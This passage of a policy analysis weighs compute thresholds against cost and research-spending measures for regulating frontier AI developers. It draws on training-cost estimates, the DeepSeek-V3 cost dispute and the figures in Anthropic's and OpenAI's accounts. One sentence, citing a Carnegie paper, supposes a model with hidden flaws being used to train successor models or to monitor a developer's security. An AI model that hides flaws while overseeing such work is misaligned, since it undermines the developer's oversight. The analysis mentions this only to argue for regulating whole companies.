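President Biden's executive order left the compute used to generate synthetic data out of the total, while the EU AI Act includes it. But some newer uses of models in preparing data are hard to classify under either approach. The Chinese developer Moonshot used models to build whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Models can also select the best documents from a large collection, or add the intermediate steps to a mathematics problem. A rule that counts "synthetic data generation" would need to specify whether that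 includes such work.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Developers had practical reasons to look beyond pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of usable text exist, when leading models were already using around 15 trillion. News reports at the time described disappointing results from larger pre-training runs, though Caputo notes that researchers disagreed about whether pre-training was reaching a limit.

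Reinforcement learning was another way to improve models. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI used this to produce o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. At its high reasoning setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

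That comparison has two weaknesses. Epoch AI isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1 also used more compute on each answer, so training doesn't account for the whole gain. A cleaner case is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training an existing model with reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during that training, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

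SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards the total, but this solves only part of the problem, because it treats each operation as equal to one in pre-training when it may contribute much more to capability. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one pre-trained with 10^26. They still recommended leaving work after pre-training out of the count, partly because it used little compute.

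Reinforcement learning now uses more compute than it once did. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reinforcement learning started at a tenth of pre-training compute, even tenfold growth every five months would bring it level with pre-training in about seven months. Growth at that speed can't last long, because reinforcement learning soon takes up most of a developer's chips and can then grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

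The graders also use compute. Developers often train separate reward models to score a model's attempts, and may generate millions of responses in the process. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their system's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The compute rules that Epoch AI examined did not count the operations used to train and run such graders.

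### Compute spent on answering

A finished model can also improve without further training if it reasons for longer, produces many answers and picks the best, or uses tools such as a web browser or a coding environment. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, an Anthropic product that gives Claude models access to files, databases and other tools, making them far better at programming than they are alone.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more compute for each answer could raise a model below a training compute threshold to the level of one above it, which threatens the whole approach of setting such thresholds. The paper also says the gains are limited, since a model of GPT-4's generation might not make good use of most of the compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount for each answer. Developers have to do research to raise this limit, though in one set of results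 the gains had not levelled off even after a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

A threshold that also counted the compute used to generate answers would be difficult to apply. That compute depends on the user, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Developers also can't know the total before release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10^26 for pre-training and adding a smaller second threshold, but still describes the problem as serious.

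A count of training operations can't show how much more a model can do when a user is willing to pay for extra compute, but testing may. *AI #172*, a June 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, quotes recommendations from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Brown wants developers to report test results together with the compute, money or time the model used to get them. He also wants companies' safety policies to take this compute into account when they decide whether a model is dangerous, and wants models tested at several budgets.

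### The defence of compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay raised relevant challenges but misdescribed the existing rules and overlooked that a threshold is only meant to select models for testing. They also argued that better algorithms don't amount to evasion, since they spread gradually and regulators can respond. If the relation between compute and performance weakens, regulators can add other measures, such as capability tests or numbers of users.

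*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) takes a similar position and calls compute thresholds a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" way to select models that might be dangerous. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that without them, regulators might have to require tests that many start-ups couldn't afford, for thousands of models that almost certainly pose no serious danger. With a threshold above the compute of GPT-4, only a few of the richest companies would have to test for abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon. If the tests found nothing, regulators could raise the threshold for the next generation.

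This argument depends on Transformer's observation that, although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the models at the frontier had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a good answer to Hooker in 2024, since none of the small models in the essay's examples was among the best. McCandlish's disclosure is harder to answer because it concerns models at the frontier. A model that the threshold leaves out may never undergo the tests meant to correct the threshold's mistakes.

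Part of the defence still holds after the disclosure. Developers still know their training compute in advance, and outsiders can still check it. Epoch AI also expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute. McCandlish's statement is compatible with this if a large share of Anthropic's compute goes to experiments, reward models, synthetic data or teachers for smaller models. Anthropic would then be near the top in total compute, while many of its individual models would not be.

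### What money or energy would repair

Replacing the threshold of 10^26 operations with one based on the final training run's cost or electricity use would solve almost none of these problems, because both depend on the same chip-hours and generally fall when the number of operations falls. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations costs between about $50 million and $140 million at late 2026 rental prices, so a threshold of $200 million per run would miss it too.

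Measuring a company's total annual spending on research and development would capture work that a count of one model's operations leaves out. Measuring the electricity the company uses for research and training would capture some of that work.

| What separates compute from capability | Would yearly research spending capture it? | Would electricity for research and training capture it? |
|---|---|---|
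| Better algorithms | Yes for the company that pays for the research, no for one that copies the result | Only the experiments |
| Distillation from the company's own model | Yes | Yes |
| Distillation from another company's model | Only the price of the outputs | Only the student's training |
| Synthetic data | Yes, whether made or bought | Only data the company generates itself |
| Reinforcement learning and reward models | Yes, including staff and outside experts | Only the computing |
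| Compute spent on answering customers | No | No |

A spending measure would work best for a company such as Anthropic, if it spends heavily on developing models but trains each one with under 10^26 operations. It would work worst for a small company that copies published methods and distils someone else's model. DeepSeek's low reported training costs drew attention to this possibility, though a company can report a low cost for one training run and spend much more on research overall.

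Money and electricity are slightly better measures of reinforcement learning than a count of operations. During this training, a model generates text one token at a time, and the chips often wait for data from memory, so each operation tends to take more chip time than in pre-training. Cost and electricity use therefore rise faster than the operation count. But neither would reflect the size of the improvement in a case like o1, where a small amount of additional training made a large difference.

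The compute used to answer users' queries is a problem for all three measures. Research spending leaves out the cost of serving customers. A regulator could count the electricity used to serve them, but the total would mostly reflect a product's popularity. A simple chatbot with a hundred million users might use more electricity than a much more capable model that a few hundred researchers run for hours at a time.

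Transformer objected that money spent on a model tracks performance even less well than training compute does, but gave no figures. Even if that is true of a single model, it may not be true of a company's yearly spending, which measures the resources behind all its models together. But a yearly total can't show which of those models needs testing, and it needs its own definitions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats cost and compute as metrics that both depend on clear accounting rules. Without such rules, a company could move an expensive research project into its product budget, just as it could leave the training of a teacher model out of a count of operations.

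## Estimates of what a single model costs to train

AI companies rarely disclose what they spent on a particular model, so most published figures are outsiders' estimates. Outsiders usually start with the number of chip-hours, which they take from the developer's documents or calculate from the training compute. They then choose a price per chip-hour and decide which other costs to add. Depending on these choices, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 ranges from $40 million to $800 million.

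### Three ways to price a model

The most detailed public study is by Cottier and colleagues (2024). From a database of 796 notable machine-learning models, they took the 276 that came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. They kept the 41 that were among the ten largest by compute when released. To price the hardware, they collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 types of chip.

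Their preferred method adds the cost of electricity to the amortised cost of the hardware used for the final training run. They recommend it wherever the data allow, because large developers mostly own their chips or rent them under private agreements.

The second method uses cloud rental prices. Cottier and colleagues asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that real prices can be well below the listed ones, so by default they used the price for a three-year commitment.

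The third method covers the whole development of a model. It takes much more work, and Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor with a median of 2.2 to allow for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The evidence for this factor is thin. OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, while the smaller versions of GPT-3 add only 14% to the compute of the main one. To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project, and priced a full year's work at a median of $330,000, including company shares.

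| Component | Share of the final run's hardware and energy cost | Share of full development cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | roughly 23–29% |
| Other server parts | 29% | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff | not counted | 29–49% |

The first column gives averages across the larger sample, and the second gives ranges for the four models. The second column's range for chips is the total hardware share (47 to 64%) minus servers and network. Without equity, the staff portion drops to 19 to 33%, so the result depends heavily on how one values stock in a private company.

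### The billion-dollar forecast

The cost of training a frontier model rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 by the preferred method, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices and on the full cost of buying the hardware both gave 2.5-fold. The growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any single model, because the methods agree and an error that doubles every figure leaves the rate unchanged. Excluding models trained on Google's chips changes the rate more, to about threefold a year, because Google designs those chips itself and doesn't sell them. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate for the largest models equivalent to 2.8-fold a year.

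Cottier and colleagues extended the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4, at $40 million in March 2023, and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. But according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already under way.

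With a few weeks left, no public estimate has reached $1 billion. The largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when the trend implied about $310 million, so costs were then ahead of the forecast. The highest public estimate has hardly risen since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the highest training cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, whereas the trend implied a rise of about eighteenfold by that date.

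Secrecy explains at least part of the shortfall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a lack of money can't explain the shortfall.

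Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year, but no margin of error. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million would bring the cost to $4.7 billion by the start of 2027, almost ten times the estimate for Grok 4. Whether anyone has spent $1 billion on a run depends on whose account of leading models' compute is more accurate, David Sacks's or Sam McCandlish's.

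### GPT-4 at five prices

The GPT-4 estimates come from Cottier and colleagues, except the rental figure, which comes from Stanford HAI. The total cost including staff is calculated from hardware's share of development costs.

| What the estimate counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware value used up by the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| The final run at cloud rental prices | $79 million |
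| Hardware value used up over the whole development | $90 million |
| The whole development, including staff and electricity | about $140–190 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. This is higher than both estimates for the final run but consistent with the cost of the whole development. A law with a $100 million threshold would cover GPT-4 if the threshold included salaries or chip purchases, but not if it included only computing.

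### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open model that it described as comparable to the leading closed ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put its training cost at $5.576 million. TechSpot later wrote that this figure had caused the stock market to fall sharply.

DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Pre-training ran on 2,048 of them for less than two months.

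These chip-hours are credible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and processed 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To perform them in 2.664 million hours, each chip had to average 35% of its 16-bit peak speed, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and estimated about 2.5 million hours, but put the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price per hour. Epoch AI also found it implausible that DeepSeek had misreported the cost.

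Like V3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open model with 120 billion parameters, was cheap to train. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for it, which would cost $4.2 million at DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek stated that its figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying hardware. At an illustrative $40,000 per chip, the cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $82 million to buy. DeepSeek also trained V3 on the reasoning of one of its R1 models, a technique called distillation. The 5,000 chip-hours of post-training almost certainly don't include training that R1 model, since MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used about 258,000 H800 hours for the reinforcement learning of a single reasoning model.

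The much higher figures in circulation cover DeepSeek's whole fleet of servers, not just the training of V3. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. TechSpot's summary of the analysis puts the fleet at around 50,000 chips, worth more than $500 million. V3's cluster was about 4% of that fleet. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two companies use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research.

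A reasonable figure for the cost of the research compute behind V3 lies between these extremes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 10 to 23% of this spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the research compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million, excluding salaries. That range is based on only three companies, but it is many times DeepSeek's published figure and a small fraction of the cost of the servers.

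DeepSeek later published an even lower figure for R1, its reasoning model released in January 2025. In a *Nature* paper that September, it put the cost at $294,000, based on 147,000 H800 hours at $2 each. That covers only turning V3's base model into R1. Adding the cost of V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million, roughly twenty times the published figure. DeepSeek's arithmetic is sound in both cases, but a law with a dollar threshold would have to specify whether a model's cost includes that of the model it started from.

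*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a cost of $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter version at $2 per H100 hour. Its main measure, however, is how long the work took, including trial runs to find good settings and delays from an unstable cluster. In one search for a learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the team ran four versions on 256 chips each for 36 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that search cost about $74,000.

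### Why the same model can have several costs

The assumed price of a chip-hour can by itself distort a comparison. Stanford HAI's 2025 report estimates that Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train, about 30 times DeepSeek's figure for V3, but Llama used only 11 times as many chip-hours. The Stanford estimate implies about $5.50 per chip-hour Meta disclosed, while DeepSeek assumed $2. At $5.50, V3 would have cost $15 million.

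Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100 hours to train. It calculated a cost of $490 million both from rental prices of around $2 an hour and from depreciation plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues had found a twofold gap between these two methods, so a regulator can't convert one into the other with a fixed factor. Rental prices have since risen, and at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 an hour, the same hours would cost $674 million. The number of hours is uncertain because it rests largely on statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

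Chips that a company makes for itself have no market price, so Cottier and colleagues valued Google's by taking the geometric mean of two estimates. The low estimate scaled the production cost of an Nvidia H100 to the performance of Google's chip and left out what Google spent on design. The high estimate used the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, which includes Nvidia's profit. For the fourth generation of Google's chip, the low estimate was $2,203, the high estimate was $12,119 and the mean was $5,176.

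This uncertainty is large enough to change which of two leading models appears more expensive. When Cottier and colleagues counted the hardware value used up, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million. At cloud rental prices, GPT-4 cost $79 million and Gemini Ultra $192 million. Google knows what its chips cost to make, but a law would still have to specify whether their price includes design costs and a notional profit. If the law accepted the price that one Google division charges another, Google could largely set the cost figure itself.

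Companies that own their chips have a similar choice in how they depreciate them. When Cottier and colleagues varied their depreciation rate within its margin of error, costs changed by 10 to 15% on average, and an extremely fast rate raised them by 30%. Accounting rules that spread a purchase evenly over several years can change costs more. For hardware worth $40,000 per chip, a developer could halve the hourly cost of each chip, from $1.52 to $0.76, by depreciating it over six years instead of three.

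Wages matter if the estimate includes staff. Cottier and colleagues used wages at Google and other leading AI companies. A developer that paid its staff half as much would spend 15 to 25% less in total on the same model. Electricity prices have less effect. Epoch AI allowed for 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which puts Grok 4's electricity between $25 million and $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the total. The price of computing in China is also uncertain. Denain and Wu assumed between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour for an H800. At those prices, V3 would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

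Costs that several models share are the hardest to assign. BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, came in several sizes, and the smaller versions took about 63% of the compute. Those versions were both products and practice for the large one. A company that develops a better way to filter data may use it in every model for years. Any rule for dividing such costs among models is partly arbitrary, and the company that applies it has an interest in the result.

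Cottier and colleagues left out the costs of data centre buildings and of buying training data, both of which they considered potentially significant.

### Rankings, rough sizes and legal thresholds

For models trained on chips that are for sale, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times their estimate of the amortised cost. For GPT-4, which they put at $40 million, that is a range of $12 million to $160 million. The cost of buying the chips is easier to estimate, usually to within a factor of two, because it requires fewer assumptions.

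They could check their results against reported costs for only two models. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, 25% too low, and the preferred method gave $700,000, 65% too low. For BLOOM, the project's grant and energy records suggest that the main run cost about $1.2 million, and one estimate was above that figure and the other below it. Both developers had published unusually full records. Denain and Wu had less information about Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax, and could say only that it probably cost between $5 million and $51 million to train.

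Estimates this rough can still distinguish a $5 million training run from a $500 million one and show how fast costs are growing. They can rank models if the estimates use the same method and the models were trained on similar chips, but not if one developer bought its chips and another made its own.

Estimates of training cost provide little evidence about whether money is a better measure than compute. Stanford HAI found a direct correlation between estimated training cost and training compute, but much of that correlation comes from how cost is estimated. Researchers multiply chip-hours by a price, and they often calculate the chip-hours from the training compute. When a developer discloses too little to calculate the compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's benchmark scores. The resulting cost estimate then depends on the capability that a regulator would want it to predict.

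A regulator could use an outside estimate as a reason to ask a company for its records, but could rarely tell from the estimate alone whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. Suppose a law set the threshold at $100 million of amortised cost. With an interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, a regulator could be confident that a model was over the threshold only if the estimate exceeded about $330 million, and that it was under only if the estimate was below $25 million. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between those two figures.

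A dollar threshold for a single model would therefore have to rely on the developer's own records and a prescribed method for counting costs. The developer knows its chip-hours, invoices and payroll, so using its records would remove most of the estimation error, but the rule would still have to specify which costs to include. Setting a standard price per chip-hour would only make the rule equivalent to a threshold in chip-hours. If the rule included experiments and staff, the company would have to divide those costs among its models. Measuring the company's total research spending avoids that division.

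## What company accounts show about research spending

A regulator who wants to use a company's total research spending has to separate it from the cost of serving customers, and a company can use the same chips for research and for serving customers.

### How OpenAI divided its compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute for research and development, and about $2 billion on running models for its users. Final training runs for released models took roughly a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for unreleased models, experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

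OpenAI's totals come from investor documents of September 2024 that reached journalists. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only the part it recorded for 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. If OpenAI used three years, it spent $3 billion on research compute and $6 billion on research and training together, compared with the $4 billion a regulator would get by taking the accounts at face value.

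Epoch AI priced the final runs of models released between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, because a company pays for training some months before release. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost about $400 million with 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, roughly the middle of each range. At the top of every range, it would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research total.

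The documents predate the last quarter of 2024, so their figures are partly projections. Epoch AI thinks the totals are about right because OpenAI had around $3.7 billion in revenue that year and reportedly made a large loss. The serving figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu report $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. In theory, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this theory,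 and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai doesn't fit it, and excluding video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, so these three companies provide little evidence for or against the theory.

By these estimates, research compute costs between four and ten times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a factor of 1.2 to 4 for the operations behind a single model. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. A company's research budget also pays for work on later models. Even so, a threshold based on final training runs leaves out most of what these companies spend on research compute.

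Research spending and the size of the final training run can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, up 80% in a year, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with the next flagship model. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That figure includes the compute used to serve customers, so it is a poor guide to how fast research spending is growing.

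### What Anthropic's filing adds

A US company files a Form S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave outsiders their first audited annual accounts for the company, along with unaudited results for 2026, according to Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). The company's largest operating cost is compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this cost rose to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, from $2.334 billion a year earlier.

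Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, compares compute costs with revenue quarter by quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes an amended filing that added the third quarter of 2026. Some of the compute costs in the table are calculated from published ratios and growth rates.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
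|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $0.58 |

A company's total spending on compute doesn't show how much went to research, but comparing it with revenue can give a rough minimum. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.17 billion more on compute than it received in revenue. Unless it was serving its customers at a loss, at least that much went to research and training.

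This method fails for 2026, when revenue was higher than the cost of compute. If serving customers cost half of revenue, a ratio Epoch AI found plausible for OpenAI in 2024, it took $8.1 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 and left $0.8 billion for research. If it cost a quarter of revenue, $4.9 billion was left. The $0.8 billion figure is hard to believe, since it would mean that Anthropic had cut its research compute while its total compute spending almost quadrupled. But an outsider can't work out the true figure from these totals.

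A company's suppliers might not know how much of its computing goes to training. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has its own software for assigning work to different kinds of chips at several cloud providers. One cloud bill can cover both training and serving, so to separate the two uses, a regulator would need the company's records of which jobs ran on which chips.

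Total operating costs are an even looser guide. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which implies costs of more than $12.5 billion. Those costs include sales and administration as well as research. In the third quarter of 2026, operating costs also included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares.

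### What counts as spending

Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the amount of computing probably rose by less. The amended filing attributes $5.0 billion of the third quarter's cost to short-term commitments, which were much more expensive than comparable multi-year ones. Cape Fear Advisors compared contract prices and found that capacity for three to six months cost two to four times as much as capacity for five years. At those rates, Anthropic could have bought that computing for $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion if it had booked early enough. The difference would count as additional effort in a measure based on spending.

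Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that owes rent on its planes from the day of delivery, even if it flies them half empty. The filing doesn't give the share of contracted capacity in use, so some of the recorded cost may be for idle chips.

Whether a company rents or owns its chips also affects when the cost appears in its accounts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. The company had mostly rented its computing and recorded the rent as an expense as the capacity became available. It has since signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that companies account for such leases more like investments in equipment, spreading the cost over time.

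Suppose a developer pays $3 billion for a research cluster that it will use for five years. Its capital spending is $3 billion in the first year and nothing in the next four, while its accounts record an expense of $600 million every year. The cluster alone would exceed a $1 billion legal threshold in the first year if the law counts payments, but never if it counts expenses. A competitor that rents the same chips would have a third result that depends on its contract.

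Pay raises a similar question, because AI companies give their staff shares as well as salaries. Anthropic's share-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The company was hiring, but its valuation was also rising, which makes the same work look more expensive when staff are paid in shares. A law could exclude share-based pay, but developers could then reduce their measured spending by paying researchers more in shares and less in cash.

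### Partners and parent companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the filing doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays each company or earns through each, and that Anthropic had not yet filed the contracts under which it buys computing from them.

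A developer's cash spending can understate the computing it receives when its supplier is also an investor. The supplier might give the developer cloud credits, or provide $1.5 billion of computing for $900 million in cash and some shares. In the second case, a law that counted only cash would put the developer below a $1 billion spending threshold. A law could value the computing at market prices instead, but the regulator would then need to see the contract.

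OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. OpenAI has not filed these accounts with a securities regulator, so the public has them only because of a leak.

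Partnerships can also put the same chips in two companies' figures. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. A regulator that treated SpaceX's data centre spending as xAI's research effort and Anthropic's rent as Anthropic's would count some chips twice. Google's data centre spending also includes capacity that Anthropic rents.

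The accounts of Google, Meta and SpaceX would be hard to use even if they had no outside customers, because each company combines work on general-purpose models with other large businesses, such as search, advertising or rockets. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a large company's total AI spending can greatly overstate its work on frontier models. Google almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on that work, but a regulator who needed an exact figure would have to require Google to report it separately, because the published totals don't show it.

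Stock-market listings have so far been the best source of data, according to Denain and Wu, who found too little reliable information to include more companies. But a listing makes a company's data public only when the company decides to sell shares. A legislature can order private developers in its own country to disclose their accounts, but it has less power over foreign ones. Foreign accounts may also use different definitions. Z.ai's figure, for instance, covers only computing services bought from others, not the equipment it owns.

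Strauss and O'Reilly propose that AI developers report the number of tokens they process, and the revenue and cost per token, according to common definitions. US securities rules already require oil and gas producers to report their output, average price and average production cost in this way. The proposal is meant for investors, but it could also help regulators. If companies reported the cost of the tokens they process for customers, a regulator could subtract it from total compute spending to get a better estimate of research spending.

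### Why revenue is a different measure

Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but it measures how much a company sells. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and $386 million in 2024. A law that covered only companies with yearly revenue above $500 million would have exempted it in both years. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent about $940 million on computing and had revenue of $376 million. Investors were paying for most of its development, so its revenue was a poor measure of how much development it was doing.

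Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, but its compute costs were less than four times as high. Much of the added compute presumably served new customers, so spending on research compute may have grown even more slowly. A regulator who measured effort by revenue would have underestimated Anthropic's effort in 2024 and greatly overestimated its growth in 2026.

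Revenue is a poor measure of how much AI research a company does. The clearest example is a company that has raised billions of dollars and can do frontier research before it has a product or any revenue. A conglomerate can also have enormous revenue and do very little AI research. Revenue is more useful for deciding whether a company can afford to comply with a rule, or how large a fine should be. It also gives some indication of how widely customers use a company's models, which matters for risks that grow with the number of users.

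### The Carnegie proposal

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for regulating companies by their research spending in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their $1 billion threshold applies to past or planned yearly research spending on any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks.

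Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies because a fault in one model or process can spread. A developer might, for example, use a model with hidden flaws to train its successors or to monitor its own security. A bank's products can similarly become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so it makes sense to approve each drug separately.

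Another aim of regulating companies is to avoid deciding what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a rule that requires a report for each new model needs a threshold for how much change makes a model new. A rule for companies could instead require regular reports on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, plus a report whenever a developer makes a decision that might greatly increase either.

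Research done by AI also complicates compute thresholds. If a developer used a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then used that design to train an equally capable model below the threshold, a legislature would have to decide whether the first model's legal status also applies to the second. A company spending threshold would still cover the developer, whichever model it trained next.

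Counting money also settles some disputes about how to count operations. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it, the law counts what the developer paid for both attempts. It also counts the cost of synthetic data. But a model that keeps learning while it serves customers is as hard to handle under a spending threshold as under a compute threshold, because its running costs are partly research costs.

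The available figures are good enough to apply the sample threshold to several developers:

| Developer and period | Evidence of research spending | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion on compute | Yes |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.17 billion on compute, unless it served customers at a loss | Very probably |
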